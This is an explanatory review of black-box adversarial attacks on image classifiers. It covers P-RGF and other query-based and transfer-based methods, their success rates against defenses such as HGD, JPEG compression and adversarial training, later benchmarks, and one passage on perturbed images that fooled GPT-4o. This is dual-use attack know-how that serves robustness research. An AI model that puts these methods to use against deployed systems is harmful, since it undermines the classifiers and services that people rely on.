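P-RGF needed 43% fewer queries than RGF on Inception v3 and 61% fewer on ResNet-50, the target closest in design to the surrogate. The conference version reported a smaller reduction on ResNet-50, from 809 queries to 452. One reviewer saw little improvement over RGF because the success rates were similar. Cheng and colleagues replied that 10,000 queries are enough for either method. With a cap of 1,000 queries, RGF succeeded on 56.4% of images against Inception v3 and P-RGF on 78.6%.

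The margin over the best earlier attack was narrower. The bandit method of Ilyas and colleagues, which combines the data-dependent prior with gradients from earlier steps, needed 874, 278 and 512 queries on the three networks, with success rates of 95% to 97%. On VGG-16 it needed fewer queries than P-RGF without the data-dependent prior.

These figures also depend on the target accepting unrounded pixel values. Each test query changed a pixel value by about 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly a fortieth of one level in an ordinary 8-bit image file. Saving the image in such a file would round away most of these changes.

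### Results on defended models

Cheng and colleagues then attacked JPEG compression, random resizing and padding, and HGD. They used the first two defenses with an ordinary Inception v3, whereas the randomized entry in the contest had also used adversarial training. They smoothed v as in the translation-invariant attack for these tests. The table gives success rates under the same ℓ2 limit.

| Attack | JPEG compression | Random resizing and padding | HGD |
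|---|---|---|---|
| RGF | 41.5% | 19.5% | 50.3% |
| P-RGF | 61.4% | 60.4% | 51.4% |
| Gradient averaging | 69.4% | 72.8% | 66.6% |
| RGF with data-dependent prior | 70.4% | 54.9% | 83.7% |
| P-RGF with data-dependent prior | 81.1% | 82.3% | 89.6% |
| Gradient averaging with data-dependent prior | 80.6% | 77.4% | 87.2% |

The transfer-based prior helped most against random resizing. This defense gives each query a new random size and position, so the difference between two scores probably depends more on the random draw than on the tiny change σu, whereas the surrogate's gradient doesn't have this noise.

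Against HGD, the transfer-based prior barely improved P-RGF's success rate, although it reduced the average number of queries from 3,569 to 2,858. The data-dependent prior raised RGF's success rate by 33 points without any surrogate. Its blocky patterns are low-frequency perturbations, so this result supports the low-frequency explanation with evidence that doesn't depend on transfer. Gradient averaging reached a 66.6% success rate with the same smoothed v, so the surrogate's gradient did contain useful information about HGD, and biased sampling used it poorly. Averaging beat P-RGF on all three defenses without the data-dependent prior, but P-RGF did better on all three when that prior was added.

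Success was lower under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, or about 13 on the 0 to 255 scale. P-RGF with both priors succeeded against JPEG compression on 64.0% of images, random resizing on 66.9% and HGD on 76.0%, using around 2,000 queries on average. The translation-invariant attack had reached 81% to 83% on defenses of the same three types without any queries, though with four surrogates and a larger limit of 16.

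### Novelty and adversarial training

The second reviewer's main concern was novelty, because Thomas Brunner and colleagues had already biased an attacker's random samples towards a surrogate's gradient. Cheng and colleagues replied that Brunner's team dealt with targets that return only a label, and set the weight of the surrogate's gradient by hand. The reviewer had also pointed out that the fixed weight in their comparison, 0.5, was a poor choice and suggested a value nearer 0.05. Cheng's team ran that test, and P-RGF needed 1,021 queries on Inception v3 with the weight fixed at 0.05, compared with 745 when it adapted at each step. The adaptive weight was therefore a real contribution, even if biased sampling was not new. But the fixed-weight version never skips its 50 queries, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction came from better sampling and how much from skipping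 queries.

Another reviewer asked for a test on an adversarially trained model, which the submission lacked. In reply, the authors attacked an ImageNet network trained with PGD adversarial training, under an ℓ∞ limit of 16. The gradient of the ordinary ResNet-152 surrogate hardly transferred to this target, and P-RGF did about as well as RGF. They then switched to a surrogate that was itself adversarially trained, with a different architecture from the target. Success rose from 31.7% for RGF to 64.7% for P-RGF, and average queries fell from 1,207 to 378. The reviewer raised the paper's rating because of this result. The authors promised to add it to the final version, but the revised paper still has no adversarially trained target. The omission matters because the main experiments don't show that P-RGF's advantage depends on having a surrogate trained in a similar way to the target.

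### Later work on priors

Some later work looked for a better v. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (2020) replaced the plain surrogate gradient with directions from stronger transfer attacks and used P-RGF only for the last five iterations.

Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, examined whether a bad prior can slow an attack down. They analysed a different estimator, which measures the slope along v as well as along q random directions perpendicular to it, and adds up the results. Its expected squared cosine is

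$$\alpha^2 + \frac{q}{D-1}(1 - \alpha^2)$$

which is never below the q/D of uniform sampling. A useless prior therefore wastes at most one query per step. At α = 0.01, with the numbers of the earlier example, the corresponding cosine is about 0.0169, the same as for gradient averaging. Their convergence proofs assume a smooth, convex loss, and a neural network's loss is not convex in its input.

Their own attack experiments used the gradient estimate from the previous step as the prior, without a surrogate. The goal was to get 500 handwritten MNIST digits classified as chosen wrong digits. The prior reduced the median number of queries from 777 to 484. With half the step size, it reduced the median from 1,596 to 572, so it also made the attack less sensitive to a badly chosen step size.

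The journal version, *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks Guided by a Transfer-based Prior* (Dong, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), moves gradient averaging out of the appendix and presents it as an equal alternative to biased sampling. It also covers attackers with several surrogate models, and combines those models' gradients by projecting the target's gradient onto the space they span.

In all of this work the surrogate stays fixed. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) describes LeBA, an attack by other researchers that keeps updating the surrogate from the queries. *RobustBlack* (2024) describes two more attacks by other researchers, BASES, which uses the target's outputs to reweight a group of surrogates, and TREMBA, which trains a generator of perturbations on surrogates and then searches over the generator's inputs.

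Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), including Shuyu Cheng, first author of the P-RGF paper, returned to the label-only targets that Brunner's team had attacked in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*. Without scores, the attacker can measure how far the original image has to move in a given direction before the label changes, and search for the direction in which this distance is shortest. P-RGF doesn't suit this task because it would have to measure a distance for every random direction, and each measurement takes a binary search of many queries. A single query can show only whether a change of direction makes the distance longer or shorter. Their first method, Prior-Sign-OPT, uses only these signs, so it gives the surrogate's direction no more weight than a random one. Prior-OPT uses slightly more queries to weight each surrogate's direction by how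 well it fits the target. Ma and colleagues report that their approach was more query-efficient than 11 earlier attacks. They also criticise earlier hybrids, including Brunner's, for setting the weight empirically, which can weaken the attack when the surrogate's gradient is far from the true one.

Some attacks go further and learn the prior by training a model in advance to propose perturbations. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, compared several such attacks with a limit of 100 queries. MCGAttack, which trains its generator across several surrogates so that it adapts quickly to a new target, was the strongest on ResNet-50. It succeeded on 83% of images, and its successful attacks took four queries on average. Its success rate was between 21% and 32% against two transformers and two state-space models, which are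 newer designs. Song and colleagues' own attack uses no surrogate and had a higher success rate on every target, but it edits the picture's background, weather or colours and has no perturbation limit.

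## Later tests on old and new defenses

None of the eight defenses in the translation-invariant experiments used PGD adversarial training, and the P-RGF paper didn't test it either. In December 2019 the group posted a broader comparison, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019). They ran 15 attacks on 16 models, eight for ImageNet and eight for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. They describe both the translation-invariant attack and P-RGF but ran neither, so the benchmark tests the defenses but not those two methods.

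### Robustness curves and PGD adversarial training

A success rate at one perturbation limit can give a misleading ranking of two defenses. Dong and colleagues therefore drew two curves for each attack and defense. The first plots accuracy against the perturbation limit, ε. For each image, they searched for the smallest ε at which the attack worked, and they counted how many images the model still classified correctly at each limit. The second curve holds ε fixed and plots accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries. It distinguishes a defense that fails after 10 steps from one that fails after 100, even if accuracy eventually falls to zero for both.

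The ranking of some defenses changes with the size of the perturbation allowed. In white-box tests on CIFAR-10, a variant of adversarial training called TRADES was more accurate than ordinary PGD training when pixel values could change by up to about 13 on the 0 to 255 scale, but less accurate when they could change by up to about 38.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8. NES and NAttack are query attacks with up to 20,000 queries per image.

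| Model | No attack | I-FGSM, white-box | I-FGSM, transfer | NES | NAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 92.6% | 0.0% | 70.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD adversarial training | 87.3% | 48.3% | 70.2% | 65.5% | 48.6% |
| JPEG compression | 80.9% | 3.2% | 58.9% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Random noise inside the network | 86.1% | 23.5% | 60.0% | 79.7% | 48.6% |

PGD training kept about half the images safe from an attacker with full access, while JPEG compression was close to useless against both white-box and query attacks. Against transfer attacks, the undefended network unexpectedly did as well as the PGD-trained one, because the surrogate was unusually well matched to the PGD-trained model. Dong and colleagues made the transferred images on the TRADES model, which has the same architecture as the PGD-trained model, because images made on the other models rarely fooled either one. The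 same effect had appeared in the test run for P-RGF's reviewers.

On ImageNet the surrogate was an ordinary 152-layer ResNet. The PGD-trained model resisted white-box attacks best, and random resizing and padding was among the strongest defenses against query-based attacks. Dong and colleagues think its randomness spoils the attacker's gradient estimates. Its strong result depends partly on which attacks were used, since P-RGF had done much better than plain random sampling against random resizing. In most tests, JPEG compression and a similar cleaning step improved only slightly on the undefended Inception v3.

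They concluded overall that PGD adversarial training gave the most robust models, including under ℓ2 limits that the models hadn't been trained for. It also lowered accuracy on clean images. The PGD-trained ImageNet model classified 64.3% of them correctly, compared with 77.3% for Inception v3 with JPEG compression.

The group's next benchmark covered 55 ImageNet models and included the translation-invariant attack among its five transfer attacks. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports that adversarial training significantly improves resistance to transfer attacks, and that models with better white-box robustness generally resist them better too. Newer designs also lost less accuracy to adversarial training. Adversarially trained ResNet-50s classified 63% to 67% of clean images correctly, and 31% to 37% under AutoAttack,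 a strong white-box attack, at a limit of 4. A large Swin transformer classified 80% of clean images correctly and 62% under the same attack.

Liu and colleagues also measured how much fine detail each model needs by blurring each picture with a low-pass filter and then restoring detail until the model classified it correctly. Adversarially trained models needed less detail, so they rely more on broad, low-frequency patterns. More recent results suggest that smoothing the perturbations doesn't work especially well on these models, although one might expect it to if smooth perturbations work because defenses mainly reduce weakness at high frequencies.

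### The 2026 benchmark

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under common settings. For the attacks below, they used one ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ten steps and a perturbation limit of 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The five defenses were an adversarially trained model, the denoiser HGD and three newer methods. Of these three, randomized smoothing takes a vote over the model's predictions on many noisy copies of the image, NRP uses a network to remove perturbations, and DiffPure adds noise to the image and then removes it with an image-generating diffusion model.

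| Attack | Adversarially trained model | HGD | Randomized smoothing | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6% | 17.9% | 27.4% | 58.5% | 13.3% |
| Translation-invariant | 41.7% | 25.4% | 32.5% | 56.6% | 32.3% |
| GRA | 49.7% | 73.6% | 43.1% | 75.4% | 41.3% |
| MEF | 47.6% | 86.7% | 41.2% | 81.6% | 44.3% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 98.1% | 69.4% | 92.5% | 88.9% |

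The translation-invariant row is MI-FGSM with smoothing added, so its difference from the MI-FGSM row is the effect of smoothing. It gained 19 points against DiffPure, 7.5 against HGD and 5 against randomized smoothing, but lost 2 against NRP. Against the seven undefended targets it never gained more than 1.5 points, and against a Swin transformer it lost 9. The 2019 pattern therefore appeared again when other people ran the tests and included newer defenses. DiffPure's noise probably masks fine detail more easily than broad patterns, which would explain why the gain was largest there.

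The method is now out of date as a general-purpose attack. Its average success rate over all 13 models, 38.8%, is the lowest of the 19 attacks that Wang and colleagues class as input transformations. It does relatively well against DiffPure, though. SIA, which transforms separate blocks of the image, averages 71.1% but fools DiffPure less often than this method does, at 27.8%.

The adversarially trained model looks different from the other defenses. Across 27 gradient-based attacks, success against HGD ranges from 5.9% to 86.7%, whereas success against the adversarially trained model ranges only from 39.7% to 49.7%. It would be easy to read the bottom of that range as a weakness, since the feeblest attack already "succeeds" on two images in five. But Wang and colleagues, like the 2019 paper, also count images that the model would have got wrong anyway. If a model misclassifies a share c of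 clean images, and these stay wrong under attack, then a success rate of s means that the attack changed

$$\frac{s - c}{1 - c}$$

of the correct answers. Suppose that c is 35%, in line with the ResNet-50s in the group's 2023 benchmark. I-FGSM then changes only 7% of the correct answers, the translation-invariant attack 10%, GRA 23% and OPS, the strongest transformation attack, 40%. HGD has no such floor to speak of, because I-FGSM's rate of 5.9% leaves room for very few ordinary errors. The group's 2019 benchmark avoided the problem by computing success rates only on images that the model classified correctly to begin with.

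Smoothing added about one point against the adversarially trained model, so relying on low frequencies does not by itself make a model vulnerable to this attack. A perturbation also has to push those frequencies in a direction that affects the target, and an ordinary surrogate seems to be a poor guide to that direction. OPS, which combines many transformations of the image with random perturbations, can do considerably better than GRA or MEF even with one ordinary surrogate.

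### Larger groups of surrogates

All of these figures come from a single surrogate, while the translation-invariant attack needed four to reach its 82% average in 2019. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated that kind of test with four surrogates and with 20 in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*. They used only images that every model classified correctly, so their rates do not include ordinary classification errors.

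| Defense | MI-FGSM, 4 surrogates | Translation-invariant, 4 | MI-FGSM, 20 surrogates | Translation-invariant, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble adversarial training, Inception v3 (four models) | 78.3% | 84.9% | 97.2% | 97.3% |
| Ensemble adversarial training, Inception ResNet v2 | 69.1% | 79.6% | 95.2% | 96.6% |
| HGD | 86.4% | 89.7% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| Randomized smoothing | 59.6% | 80.0% | 82.9% | 95.3% |

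With four surrogates, the results are close to or higher than those of 2019, although the surrogates are different and the attack omits TI-DIM's random resizing. With 20, plain MI-FGSM does about as well as the translation-invariant attack on the first three defenses, and gradient smoothing still makes a difference only against randomized smoothing. Using 20 surrogates takes five times the computing time and memory of four, but an attacker can avoid most of the increase by using a random four of the 20 at each step. When Yang and colleagues did this, the translation-invariant attack still succeeded on 91% to 96% of images.

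Zhu's group went further, with 64 surrogates. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, used a limit of 8 and targeted attacks, in which the target has to give one chosen wrong label. This is a much harder goal, and it removes the problem of the floor, because a model's ordinary errors rarely land on the chosen label. The success rate fitted

$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C$$

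where T is the number of surrogates and α and C depend on the target. Each doubling of T thus adds about the same amount. The formula has to fail near 100%, and for untargeted attacks the authors had to lower the limit to 2 to see the trend at all.

They also give a theoretical motivation. If the surrogates are a random sample of all possible classifiers, the perturbation that works best on the sample approaches the one that works best on the whole population, and the gap in loss shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of surrogates. They acknowledge that public ImageNet models are not an independent random sample, so the logarithmic formula is a fit to measurements and does not follow from the theory. The fit also depends on the attack algorithm. With MI-FGSM, the surrogates' gradients increasingly cancelled out as more were added, so the main experiments used a method that searches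 for directions the surrogates have in common.

Liu and colleagues report that attack success improved by more than 70% against HGD, more than 30% against DiffPure and more than 20% against adversarially trained models. They don't say whether these are percentage points or relative gains. Percentage points are more likely, since the numbers describe rises in plotted success rates, and targeted attacks from one surrogate usually start with low success rates. If so, success against HGD rose by an average of about 12 points with each of the six doublings from one surrogate to 64.

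Liu and colleagues attacked two adversarially trained targets, one trained on FGSM examples and the other an ensemble adversarially trained model like those of 2019. They conclude that more surrogates can break adversarial training and cite the paper that introduced the PGD version, but neither target was trained with PGD. The experiment therefore leaves open how a PGD-trained model would fare against 64 surrogates.

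The paper's best-known figure, success above 90% on the commercial model GPT-4o, comes from a separate experiment with different surrogates, a limit of 16 and a looser test of success. An attack succeeded if the model's description of the picture mentioned the chosen object. The success rate was 99% for cats, 97% for birds and 91% for ships, but 89% for deer and 52% for cars. With a limit of 8, it was between 22% and 58%.

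### P-RGF against other query attacks

P-RGF has had fewer independent tests. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) ran 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet, using a single codebase, *BlackboxBench*. Among attacks that read the target's scores, they found that those that also used a surrogate model, including P-RGF, needed fewer queries and smaller perturbations. Later methods have since overtaken P-RGF, and the best score-based attack in the benchmark was MCG, which uses a pre-trained generator.

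Zheng and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transfer better between models with the same type of training, which they attribute to the models relying on similar frequencies. An attacker who knows how the target was defended should therefore choose a surrogate with the same type of training.

Attacks can also save queries without a surrogate. Square, an attack from late 2019, adds random square blocks to the image and keeps each one that brings the target closer to an error. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey that covers both Square and P-RGF, reports that Square needed far fewer queries than the bandit method on ImageNet, while P-RGF's lead over the bandit method had been fairly small. Square is therefore a serious rival to P-RGF, but this doesn't settle which is better, and Mahmood and Rathbun warn that success rates from different papers are comparable only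 if the attackers worked under the same conditions. Their survey also classes P-RGF as a score-based attack, a group it describes as needing no knowledge of the training data, although P-RGF's surrogate had learned from the same data as its targets.

### Shared training data and classes

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, regard this kind of sharing as a flaw in most of the literature. A real attacker may not know which images the target was trained on or which classes it can predict. Models trained on the same data tend to develop similar internal representations, so tests in which the surrogate and target share data make transfer look easier than it would be in practice.

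To measure the effect, they collected about two million new photographs from sources such as Flickr and Google, and trained surrogates on small sets of classes. They then trained a generator to produce universal perturbations, each of which has to work on many images, and used them to attack undefended ImageNet models. The table gives the average drop in the targets' accuracy, in percentage points.

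| Surrogates | New data, about 25 classes | Same data and 1,000 classes as the target |
|---|---|---|
| Three networks | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| Four networks, two of them VGGs | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| Four networks, two of them ResNets | 58.1 | 71.9 |

Sharing inflated transfer by 4 to 14 points, but most of the transfer remained without it. The comparison also changes the data and the number of classes together, and the number of classes could account for much of the gap. With new data throughout, the drop for three networks grew from 34 points with two classes to 54 with about 25. However, ImageNet's pictures came from online sources similar to those of the new data, so an attacker with less similar photographs might do worse.

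Both 2019 papers are open to the objection, although Jalwana and colleagues tested neither method. In the translation-invariant experiments, the surrogates and defenses all used ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and two of the four surrogates had the same architectures as adversarially trained targets. The 82% average is therefore for an attacker who knows the task well, and it might be lower for one who doesn't. However, the attackers in the 2017 contest had the same advantage.

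For P-RGF, the objection mostly concerns the number of queries. A surrogate trained on other data would probably give a gradient further from the target's, so the attack would need more of them. But even uniform random sampling, which uses no surrogate, rarely failed within its limit of 10,000 queries on undefended networks.
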